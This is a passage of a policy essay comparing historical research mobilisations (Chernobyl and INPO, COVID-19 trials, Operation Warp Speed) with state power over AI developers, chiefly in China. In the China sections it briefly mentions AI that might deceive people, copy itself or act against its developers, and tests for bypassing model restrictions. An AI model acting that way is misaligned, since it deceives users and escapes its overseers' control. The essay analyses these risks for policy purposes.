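American plants became more reliable after 1979, and Camacho cites a 1998 study from MIT that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The Americans clearly gained a lasting organisation that looks for faults before they cause accidents. The Soviet Union repaired its reactors, but five years after Chernobyl it still had no law on nuclear power, and Shteynberg's commission thought its regulator lacked the money, staff and legal powers to do the job.

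AI companies would find INPO hard to copy. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing other utilities how they worked, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. The new reactor companies are more like AI companies, and they have been slow to join. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. The government could make membership a condition of a licence, which would require far less power than the Soviet state had.

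### The openness objection

Critics of centralised mobilisation can accept that the Soviet state repaired its reactors quickly and still object that it was slow to admit they needed repair. The time that people spend in danger after experts first notice a fault has two parts:

*time in danger = time to admit the fault + time to fix it*

Chernobyl happened ten years and five months after the Leningrad accident and about two and a half years after the rod measurements. The government then announced the main changes in less than seven weeks and took a few years to complete them. Even immediate repairs after the accident would not have prevented most of the danger, which came from the delay before it. Concentrated power can lengthen that kind of delay, but advocates of a centralised state usually count only how fast it moves once it decides to act. At Chernobyl the designers, their supervisors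 and, until 1984, the inspectors all answered to one ministry, and no newspaper or court could take up a warning that the ministry ignored.

The secrecy continued after the explosion. Sweden raised the alarm on 28 April, when workers at one of its power stations set off radiation detectors, and Moscow issued a brief statement that evening. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May. By then many children had been drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine, and doctors later found thousands of thyroid cancers among them. A prompt warning would have prevented some of these cancers. Foreign governments also objected to the silence. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, says it helped prompt two international agreements, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping with them.

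Some secrecy prevents misuse. A government should not publish instructions for making a weapon, and an AI project that finds a way around a model's safeguards has good reason to keep the method secret until developers have fixed it. But that does not justify the secrecy about the RBMK. Knowing about the rods would not have helped anyone build a bomb, and the people who most needed to know were Soviet operators with security clearance. The Army had made a similar mistake at Oak Ridge. Even when a fault is too dangerous to publish, a government can tell the people who run the system and an inspector who is independent of its builders.

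INPO also depends on some secrecy, keeping its plant reports confidential so that utilities will be frank with its inspectors. In 1992 an American court let the NRC withhold such reports from the public. The public therefore cannot easily check INPO's work, but the operators of other plants learn of the faults, which did not happen after Leningrad.

The other reply is that private companies in democracies hide faults too. In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, the kind of valve that would stick open there stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake of cutting back the cooling water. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. This closely resembles what happened between the accidents at Leningrad and Chernobyl,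 although the American company seems to have been careless rather than secretive.

A clearer case of concealment occurred at Davis-Besse long after its owner had joined INPO. In 2001 the NRC asked plants like it to check for cracks around the openings in the reactor lid. The owner gave the NRC false information about its past inspections and won permission to keep the plant running until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost through the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The owner paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

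So neither private ownership nor inspection by other companies guarantees openness. But the NRC was independent of the company that ran Davis-Besse, and it could force the plant to shut down for inspection. Soviet inspectors had no such independence in 1983, when engineers measured the rod fault. A state that took over its AI developers would need to keep its inspectors outside the ministry that ran those developers, and a government that wants fast results may see such inspectors as an obstacle.

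## COVID-19 research in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic set off the fastest large redirection of scientists on record. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and within a few months people in almost every field of science were writing about the disease. Most of them switched to it without being ordered to, but governments chose and paid for the biggest drug trials and the vaccine programmes. Their approaches differed, and comparing the results is probably the best test of the objection that hurried research is poor.

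### The scale of the shift

Hill and colleagues (2025) found in *The pivot penalty in research* that about 4.5 per cent of new scientific papers concerned COVID-19 by May 2020. Ioannidis and colleagues (2021) found about 210,000 such papers in a large publication database by August 2021, written by some 720,000 people from all 174 fields in the study.

Doctors moved just as quickly. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counted almost 700 new trials in the first 100 days, with plans to enrol nearly 400,000 people. By comparison, researchers usually register 250 to 342 HIV trials in a year.

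Many of the new trials duplicated each other. By June 2020 almost a quarter of the randomised COVID-19 trials in the main American registry were testing chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine, two old malaria drugs, according to *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*. Only about a third of these randomised trials had more than one site, and a single hospital rarely has enough patients for a clear result.

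### How many patients a trial needs

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be alike in every other way. Chance also affects who dies, and a small trial can't tell its effects from those of the drug. If *p₁* is the share of patients who die without the drug and *p₂* the share who die with it, a trial needs roughly this many patients:

*patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

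The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the drug does nothing. If 20 per cent of patients normally die and a drug cuts this to 15 per cent, the trial needs about 900 patients in each group. Because the formula squares the difference, testing a drug that saves half as many people takes about four times as many patients.

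*Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* found that, among trials registered by 3 April 2020, the typical randomised trial planned to enrol only 134 patients per group.

### Britain's RECOVERY trial

RECOVERY, a trial the University of Oxford ran in National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, avoided this problem by being very large and very simple. On 1 April 2020 the UK's chief medical officers asked hospitals to enrol patients in RECOVERY and two other national trials, and discouraged doctors from giving unproven drugs outside a trial. The government's research funder paused most other studies, which freed nurses to help but delayed research on other diseases. Doctors and patients could still refuse to take part in the trials.

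*Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* reports that the organisers of the RECOVERY trial started recruiting nine days after they submitted the protocol. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report that 176 NHS organisations took part. Staff entered each patient on a website, which assigned a treatment at random. They filled in one more form when the patient went home, died or reached 28 days, and the researchers took much of the remaining information from routine NHS records. Several treatments shared one comparison group, and the organisers could drop a drug that failed and add a new one without starting another trial. NATAP, a website that reports on medical research, says RECOVERY enrolled about 15 per cent of all COVID-19 patients in British hospitals.

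Its most important result concerned dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that calms the immune system. Doctors disagreed about steroids, and many guidelines advised against them. Between 19 March and 8 June, RECOVERY assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone. The organisers announced the result on 16 June. Horby and colleagues later gave these death rates after 28 days:

| Breathing support at the start | Dexamethasone | Usual care |
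|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Among patients on ventilators, the drug prevented about one death for every eight people treated. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit, and the drug may even have harmed them, although chance could explain the difference. A small trial that mixed these patients together could easily have missed the benefit to those on ventilators.

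Six other randomised trials found no difference in deaths, according to *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*, and the combined evidence for steroids depended heavily on RECOVERY. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* notes that RECOVERY used no placebo, so doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug. This matters less for counting deaths than for judging symptoms.

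RECOVERY also showed that hydroxychloroquine did not work. Of the patients who received it, 27 per cent died, compared with 25 per cent of those who did not. President Trump had promoted the drug, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised its emergency use in March. The FDA withdrew the authorisation ten days after RECOVERY announced the result.

### American trials

The United States had far more COVID-19 patients than Britain but no national health service to enrol them in studies. Hospitals and companies mostly designed their own. In a Pink Sheet report on the early "scattershot" research, leaders of the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, blamed poor coordination for the use of unproven and potentially harmful drugs.

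Two FDA officials, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, estimated that only about 5 per cent of trials were both randomised and large enough to give a statistically reliable answer (PharmTech, 2021). Woodcock had earlier put the share at about 6 per cent of trial arms (the groups of patients within trials), according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 should force soul searching over fragmented US clinical trials system*.

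The 5 per cent figure covers trials worldwide, although people often quote it as a verdict on American research. In *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials*, Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022) used looser criteria and judged 29.9 per cent of early trials informative. They found that trials with an American centre were better designed than the rest. The NIH also ran a good trial of the antiviral remdesivir, with more than 1,000 patients, and had results by the end of April. So American research was probably no worse than most other countries', and Britain was unusual in doing better.

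The testing of blood plasma from recovered patients shows the value of coordinating research. American doctors gave the plasma to more than 90,000 people under an emergency programme, but the programme had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the plasma helped. The RECOVERY trial compared about 11,500 patients, roughly half of whom received plasma, and found that 24 per cent of each group died.

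### China's early trials

Chinese doctors, who faced the disease first, had registered more than 200 trials by the end of February 2020. *Quality Assessment of the Chinese Clinical Trial Protocols* found serious weaknesses in the plans for randomised trials, especially in how researchers chose and measured the main outcome.

An early trial of 199 patients in Wuhan tested lopinavir–ritonavir, a combination of HIV drugs. The trial was quick and carefully run, and its results appeared in March. About 19 per cent of the treated patients died, compared with 25 per cent of the others. But with so few patients, the result was consistent with anything from a 17-percentage-point fall in the death rate to a 6-point rise. RECOVERY later tested the same drugs in a comparison of about 5,000 people and found no benefit.

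China then ran out of patients because its lockdowns worked. A trial of remdesivir in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, planned to enrol 453 people but stopped in March with 237, too few to settle whether the drug helped. Other trials also ran short of patients. *External control arms* describes a follow-up of 516 randomised trials registered worldwide by 9 April. By October, 30 per cent had not begun recruiting and only about 10 per cent had reported results. Of the fourteen investigators who explained why they had stopped, eight cited falling case numbers. These figures are not specific to China, but China had registered many of the earliest trials and controlled its outbreak first.

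China's government had more power over its hospitals than Britain's did, yet it did not concentrate patients in a few large trials before it ran out of them. *Pandemic preparedness* credits the RECOVERY trial's speed to the centralised structure of the NHS. A country can have a centralised health service without being a centralised state. For AI, the equivalent might be a national testing institute that every developer already works with.

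The Chinese government restricted what scientists could publish. On 3 January 2020 the health commission told laboratories not to release information about the new illness without permission. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, let a colleague in Australia publish the genome on 11 January, and officials closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification". In April CNN reported on notices that two Chinese universities had posted and then removed. Under the notices, papers on the virus's origin needed approval from a university committee, the education ministry and a central government task force before submission to a journal.

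The controls applied most strictly to the question that might have embarrassed the government, but Chinese scientists could still publish a great deal about treatments. A state that mobilised AI researchers could likewise welcome work on securing models while suppressing evidence that one of its own models was dangerous.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government did much better with vaccines than with drug trials. In May 2020 it announced Operation Warp Speed, led by Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, and General Gustave Perna, an expert in military supply. The programme is known mainly for vaccines, but it also had a team that looked for drugs to attack the virus or manage its complications, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2022), which supports the FDA's research.

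Slaoui did not know which kind of vaccine would work, so the government backed two candidates in each of three technologies. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making one of the virus's proteins. Viral-vector vaccines use a harmless virus to carry similar instructions. Protein vaccines contain the protein itself.

| Technology | Candidate | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|
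| mRNA | Pfizer and BioNTech | December 2020 |
| mRNA | Moderna | December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson | February 2021 |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca and Oxford | None |
| Protein | Novavax | July 2022 |
| Protein | Sanofi and GSK | None |

If the government had backed only the protein vaccines, which used the most familiar of the three technologies, Americans would have waited until 2022 for a vaccine. The wartime penicillin programme had also backed several approaches at once.

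The government also agreed to buy vaccines before it knew whether they worked. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised them. Pfizer paid for its own development and took the risk of failure, but it knew it would have a buyer. Moderna was smaller and had never sold a product, so the government paid for its trials as well. Companies built production lines and made doses while the trials were still running, and would have thrown the doses away if a vaccine had failed.

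Officials used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to give vaccine makers priority over other customers for scarce supplies such as filters and the large bags for growing cells. This caused problems abroad. In 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked the US government to let American suppliers export the materials he needed. An AI safety programme that got priority for advanced chips could cause similar resentment among allies.

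The companies kept their trials large despite the hurry. Pfizer's had more than 43,000 participants and Moderna's more than 30,000, and both vaccines prevented about 95 per cent of cases. The hurry threatened quality mainly through political pressure. In the autumn of 2020 the FDA wanted the companies to follow at least half the participants in each trial for two months after their last dose, which made authorisation before the November election unlikely. The White House held up the FDA's guidance, but the FDA was able to resist in a way the Soviet reactor inspectors never had been. It published the requirement anyway, and the companies followed it.

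The scientists also built on years of earlier research. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed in 2005 how to alter mRNA so that it did not set off a damaging immune reaction. Other researchers spent years developing the tiny fat particles that carry it into cells. After outbreaks of two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, government scientists and their university partners learned how to hold the viral protein in the shape that produces the best immune response. Moderna could therefore settle on a design two days after the genome appeared. In the *BMJ*, Lalani and colleagues (2023) traced at least $31.9 billion of US government spending on these mRNA vaccines, of which only $337 million, about 1 per cent, came before the pandemic.

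China lacked that preparation. Its government also backed several vaccine technologies at once, and its companies quickly produced vaccines from killed virus, but it did not approve a Chinese mRNA vaccine until 2023. Aschenbrenner wanted an Operation Warp Speed for alignment. The programme is a good model for how to spend money quickly, but it had decades of research to build on, and alignment researchers have much less.

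### The pivot penalty

A state that redirects researchers also has to ask how good they will be at their new work. Hill and colleagues measured this for science as a whole. They compared the journals that each paper cited with the journals its authors had cited in their recent papers. They turned each list into a vector, a row of numbers recording how often each journal appeared, and calculated:

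*size of the pivot = 1 − cosine similarity of the two vectors*

A score of 0 means the authors drew on the same journals in the same proportions as before, and a score of 1 means the two lists shared no journals.

The study covers more than 25 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Hits made up 7.4 per cent of the papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. They named this decline the *pivot penalty*. The penalty appears in nearly every field and in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades.

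Weaker researchers might change subject more often. To allow for this, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person and looked at researchers whom outside events had pushed or pulled into new work. Some had to change direction because journals retracted other people's papers that they had relied on. COVID-19, by contrast, drew researchers towards a new subject. Those who published on it had moved unusually far from their earlier work. Again, those who had moved furthest had less impact than those who were already close to the subject.

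Citations are an imperfect measure of quality because they depend on whether other scientists notice a paper, and newcomers have fewer contacts in the field. During the pandemic, even weak papers on COVID-19 attracted many citations because the topic was popular. The study also does not show that pivots are a mistake. If moving cuts a researcher's chance of a hit from 7.4 to 2.2 per cent, the move is still worthwhile when a hit in the new field is worth more than about 3.4 times as much as one in the old. A vaccine in 2020, or a way to control dangerous AI, could easily be worth that much.

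Researchers also fare worse when they change fields early in their careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) studied applications for doctoral places at one American university. The further applicants moved from their earlier field, the less likely they were to be admitted and, if admitted, to graduate. Those who moved further did not reliably produce work with greater impact. A state that wants to train AI safety researchers from other disciplines should therefore expect more of them to drop out.

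*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) studied American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues before relations between the countries worsened. Those who changed topics tended to lose citations, but those who stayed close to their old topics lost more funding. Governments can therefore push scientists to change topics by changing what gets funded, even if the scientists' papers are cited less as a result.

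### The price of changing a scientist's direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) asked how much money it takes to get scientists to change research topics voluntarily. The NIH lets most researchers propose their own projects, but it also reserves some grants for topics it chooses. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers explains that the NIH sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. He compared these topics with applicants' earlier publications to measure how much each applicant would have to change their research, and estimated how strongly extra money attracted scientists whose past work was less similar to the topic. His model also accounted for scientists avoiding grants that they expect many others to seek.

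Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) includes the abstract of a 2018 version of the paper. In that version, moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of the published version says that a small change requires a substantial amount of money, but gives no figure. ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation*, a summary by an American science advocacy group, gives a premium of only about 65 per cent, so the exact price is uncertain. It also reports that many scientists went back to their old interests when the grant ended.

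Myers nevertheless found that targeted grants might be worth their cost, because more productive scientists applied for them. This qualifies the pivot penalty, since a government that offers enough money can choose which scientists it redirects.

At the 2018 price, moving 1,000 laboratories would cost an extra $1 billion a year, which is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars investors are putting into AI. But the NIH scientists mostly worked at universities and hospitals, where salaries are modest. A leading machine learning researcher might want far more than $1 million to leave a frontier developer, and some would refuse any offer because they want to build the most capable systems. The NIH also could not give orders. A state that could assign people would pay less in grants, but its workers would probably be less willing.

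### From machine learning to alignment

Whether the pivot penalty matters for AI safety depends on how far machine learning researchers would have to move. Hill and colleagues did not measure moves from machine learning into AI safety, but their method would probably count many of these moves as short, because many alignment papers appear at the same conferences as other machine learning papers and cite the same work.

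That seems right for much of the field. Someone who trains language models can use the same code and computers to study how a model works internally, or to test whether it will deceive its users. *Whose Safety?* found a shift in safety papers towards robustness, defence and control, and this shift has brought the subject closer to ordinary machine learning. The move is a bigger change for agent foundations, which relies on mathematics and philosophy, and for security, which needs people who know how attackers break into networks.

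Some evidence also suggests that machine learning researchers benefit from changing topics. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied them during the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. After 2013, those who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers but had less impact. The paper contrasts this with the penalty for changing topics that Hill and colleagues found, and suggests that adapting is more beneficial when a whole field is changing. But the researchers who adapted were moving towards methods that clearly worked, and alignment has no comparably successful method to attract them.

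Even a short move can go wrong if it takes people away from what they do well. An engineer may have the technical skills to run a safety test but not know which failures to look for. RECOVERY handled a similar problem by asking very little of the doctors and nurses who enrolled patients. Most were not experts in trial design and did not need to be, because a small team at Oxford had designed the trial. The state could similarly have the few hundred experienced safety researchers design experiments that thousands of engineers then carry out. This division of labour will matter even more if AI systems take over much of the research.

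### Was the research poor because it was hurried?

Small trials were common in medical research before the hundreds of useless COVID-19 trials that critics of mobilisation can point to. Califf and colleagues (2012) found that 62 per cent of the trials registered in the United States between 2007 and 2010 planned to enrol 100 people or fewer. Managed Healthcare Executive's *COVID-19 trials too small to give clear answers* describes an analysis of 1,200 COVID-19 studies, almost 40 per cent of which had fewer than 100 people. The two samples differ somewhat, but they give no sign that hurry made trials smaller. The usual system, in which each hospital or company designs its own study, performed badly when everyone had the same question.

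RECOVERY and the vaccine trials produced excellent evidence despite being as hurried as other COVID-19 research. They had central planning and enough patients, and their leaders saved time on paperwork, manufacturing and recruitment without lowering the standard of proof. This answers much of the objection that hurried research is poor, but only for testing. RECOVERY tested existing drugs, using methods from decades of earlier trials.

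In an AI version of RECOVERY, a government would ask every frontier developer to try the same few safety methods and count the same kinds of failure. A developer can run a test millions of times, which no hospital can do. But copies of one model share its flaws, so researchers would learn little about the next model from a million runs. With only a handful of frontier developers, the government would have few distinct models to compare.

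Some hurried research did harm. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals, claiming that hydroxychloroquine had raised death rates. The World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug within days. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that refused to let independent auditors see them. Outside scientists noticed impossible figures, such as more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded, and the journal retracted the paper 13 days after publishing it.

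Peer reviewers at one of the world's leading medical journals had missed the error. The outsiders caught it because the paper was public and they could compare it with official statistics. If a government had kept the study inside a secret programme, the few people allowed to read it might not have included anyone who knew the Australian figures.

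## China and its AI developers

China's government can make its AI companies stop an activity within days, and it has shown this several times since 2020. It has rarely told them to research how to keep AI under control. Its safety rules mostly concern what models tell the public, while its largest programmes aim to make AI more capable and spread its use. Advocates of a centralised state are right about much of Beijing's power, but Beijing has not yet shown that it wants to use that power to redirect research toward safety.

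### Registration and security assessments

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which originally policed online content. In 2022 it began requiring companies to register their recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts and products people see. According to a policy history from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, officials learned from this what information was useful and what changes they could realistically demand. They later adapted the register for generative AI.

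Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services by March 2025. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and assessors check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, of which at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of ordinary ones, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything.

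Beijing therefore has a test with a pass mark, but it measures only the content of a model's answers. Under the standard, companies should also watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but there is no test for either. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so a dangerous model could run inside the company for months without being registered.

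The companies also had some say in the rules. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in training data and answers, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the CAC softened the final version that July.

Enforcement has since become stricter, mainly over the labels that companies must put on AI-generated content, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised two ByteDance apps, the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI. Regulators concentrate on missing labels partly because they are easy to spot.

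### Money and computing power

Chinese authorities set up an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, by the Carnegie Endowment's count, and a 2017 national plan directed this money towards AI. Johnson (2025) writes in *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'* that companies must follow the party's priorities to get capital, contracts and government data. Under a 2025 plan, companies that take part in major state projects must also contribute their intellectual property to national pools.

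A pool of this kind could spread a safety method from one developer to all the others. The US government similarly spread penicillin methods by making drug companies share them. However, Johnson describes the pools as a tool of industrial policy and gives no example of their use for safety.

The state also builds data centres. In 2023 the city of Beijing announced that it would combine computing power from several cloud providers for AI developers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). A government that allocates computing power could reserve some for safety research. But China is short of advanced chips, partly because of American export controls. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the level at which California's main AI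 safety law begins to apply. Officials who think China has too few chips to compete will be reluctant to take any away from capability work.

### State laboratories

The Chinese government has its most direct control over the research institutes it funds. The city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020 to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human. Other state-backed institutes do more on safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a government telecommunications academy have tested AI models. Some of their tests look for answers that might harm China's image, and others look for advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality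 of this work is not always clear.

A ministry could order these institutes to work on alignment, much as the party reassigned nuclear specialists in 1961. But companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build China's most capable models and employ most of the people who know how to train them. State researchers have one advantage over their American counterparts, because many Chinese developers publish their models' *weights*, the internal settings that determine how a model responds. Outsiders can therefore study the models without asking permission.

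### Party influence and the crackdown of 2020–22

The state can also place people inside companies. In 2021 a state-controlled investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Many private companies also have a party branch. A director or branch secretary can pass on Beijing's wishes and report what managers are planning, but will rarely know enough about AI to judge whether a safety team is doing useful work.

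Between 2020 and 2022 the government acted far more openly. It halted the payments company Ant Group's public share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed its shares in the United States. It also destroyed most of the country's private tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

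The Carnegie Endowment links the crackdown to a pattern in which Beijing tightens control when it feels strong and promotes growth when it feels vulnerable. The economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021, and many party officials believed that China had caught up with the United States in AI, so they thought the country could withstand strict control. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they saw that China was behind. Growth fell to about 3 per cent that year, and the government began to loosen its rules.

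A few years of policy are thin evidence for a cycle. The theory also does not clearly predict what comes next, because in 2025 China had growing confidence in its AI but a weak economy. If the theory is roughly right, though, it is bad news for advocates of mobilisation. Beijing would be least willing to move its engineers onto safety if China were behind in a close race, which is when its developers would be most tempted to neglect safety.

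Companies cannot easily escape state control by leaving China. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese authorities reviewed the sale and had it reversed.

### Switching off AI during the university entrance exam

The clearest recent example of fast compliance comes from the *gaokao*, the university entrance exam. Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) reports that 12.9 million people registered for it in 2026. Students often photograph a question and ask an AI model to solve it, so someone with a hidden phone could do the same in the exam hall. Before the exams began on 7 June, state television asked the main AI platforms about their plans, and all of them said they would restrict exam-related functions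 during exam hours, according to the South Korean news report *중국 AI 기업들, 대입 시험 '가오카오' 기간 문제풀이 기능 통제* (SBS, 2026).

伍 and 霍 (2026), two reporters in Shenzhen, describe in *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* how they used two phones to send a picture of a mock exam paper to Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, at 8:30 on the first morning of the gaokao. Doubao replied on one phone that the function was off to keep the exam fair and would return after each session, while the upload failed on the other with a message that the picture was unacceptable. Once the exam had started, the reporters tried the same picture on chatbots from Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and all three refused.

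The companies acted before they received detailed orders. 世界新聞網, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reported in *豆包、騰訊元寶…中國高考期間 多家AI平台證實禁識圖答題* (2026) that Doubao's customer service was already telling people in late May that the app would not answer questions from images during the gaokao, China's college entrance exam, but said it had not yet received a notice. Regulators had demanded similar restrictions in 2025, so the companies knew what to expect.

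Producing research is much harder than blocking a feature. The companies already knew how to recognise a photograph of an exam paper, they lost only one function for a few hours, and anyone with a phone could catch a company that disobeyed. An official who ordered a company to study alignment could not check compliance so easily. The company could assign weak staff to the project or rename its existing work, and the official might not find out for years.

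Beijing's power to shut down AI services would still be valuable if a new model turned out to be dangerous, because it could probably get every large Chinese platform to withdraw the model within a day. It could do much less if the model's weights had been published, because people all over the world would already have copies. About 70 per cent of the modified models on the sharing site Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to the consultancy Trivium China.

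### What "safety" covers in Chinese policy

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for everything from faulty products to threats against the party. The 2024 standard groups 31 risks into five categories. The first covers violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government or statements that damage the country's image. The other four are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine.

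Senior officials take a similarly broad view of AI risk. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six main risks from AI, including the threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Singer and colleagues write that Chinese regulators had seen dangers in powerful future systems by 2021 but prioritised "content security", meaning control over what AI tells people.

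Some work on content control also helps with other dangers. An engineer who can stop users from tricking a model into criticising the party can use similar methods to stop them from getting instructions for a weapon. But content control does little to show whether a model would act against its developers if it had the chance. Totals for Chinese "safety" staff or spending are therefore hard to compare with American ones without knowing what work they cover.

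### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Chinese scientists and former officials launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the three institutes that test models, and a research centre under the industry ministry that had previously done little on AI safety.

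When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA in June 2025, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it did not test models. Britain's institute, by contrast, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its telephone number belonged to Tsinghua. Its main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government, though its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese, which suits different audiences.

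Some of the people behind CnAISDA are worried about AI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". He and his colleagues have access to senior leaders, and Singer and colleagues think Yao's group may have influenced President Xi's recent statements. Their concern and access make China's leaders more likely to recognise a danger in time, but CnAISDA cannot give companies orders.

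Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have also signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance. These are a Chinese version of the promises developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set limits on acceptable risk. A Chinese company would probably find such a promise harder to ignore than an American company would, because the ministry has many other ways to put pressure on it. But a promise about acceptable risk does not commit a company to any particular amount of research.

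### The industry ministry's benchmark

On 13 July 2026 a research centre under China's industry ministry invited companies and experts to help build a standard set of AI safety tests. The centre said that existing frameworks could not meet the country's needs (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The tests will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. They will combine automated stress tests with human checks, and will look for false statements, data leaks and ways to bypass a model's restrictions.

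This is one of the clearest cases of Beijing recruiting company staff for safety work, though a small one, and the centre asked for applications by the next day. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the 2024 standard, so the centre probably took most of the risks from there. If so, the companies will also be helping to measure political obedience. Of the six qualities, only "value alignment" might cover a model that resists human control, depending on how the centre uses the term.

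### The guidelines of 9 October 2026

The party and the cabinet issued guidelines on advanced technology on 9 October 2026. According to The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026), they promised breakthroughs in AI theory, more computing power, and wider use of AI in factories, vehicles and robots. They also promised systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable".

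The party's leaders had already called for the risk-warning systems after a meeting on AI in April 2025. Xi did so again in Shanghai in July 2026, when he said that AI must always remain under human control, according to 24 часа's *Трябва да гарантираме, че ИИ винаги ще е под човешки контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report of the speech. The repeated calls may mean that the leaders are serious about these systems, but they may also mean that little progress has been made.

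In the same October document, the party and cabinet invoked the whole-of-nation system, this time to speed up the development and deployment of "landmark products". For safety, they called for monitoring and emergency plans, which ministries can run without moving many researchers into safety work.

The guidelines also warned against bubbles and "swarm-like" rushes into new industries, and officials who lose large sums through careless investment will be held accountable. This might prevent another fraud like that of the chip company HSMC, but it might also make local officials wary of funding safety research, which often produces no results they can show.

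### Is there a concerted push for AGI?

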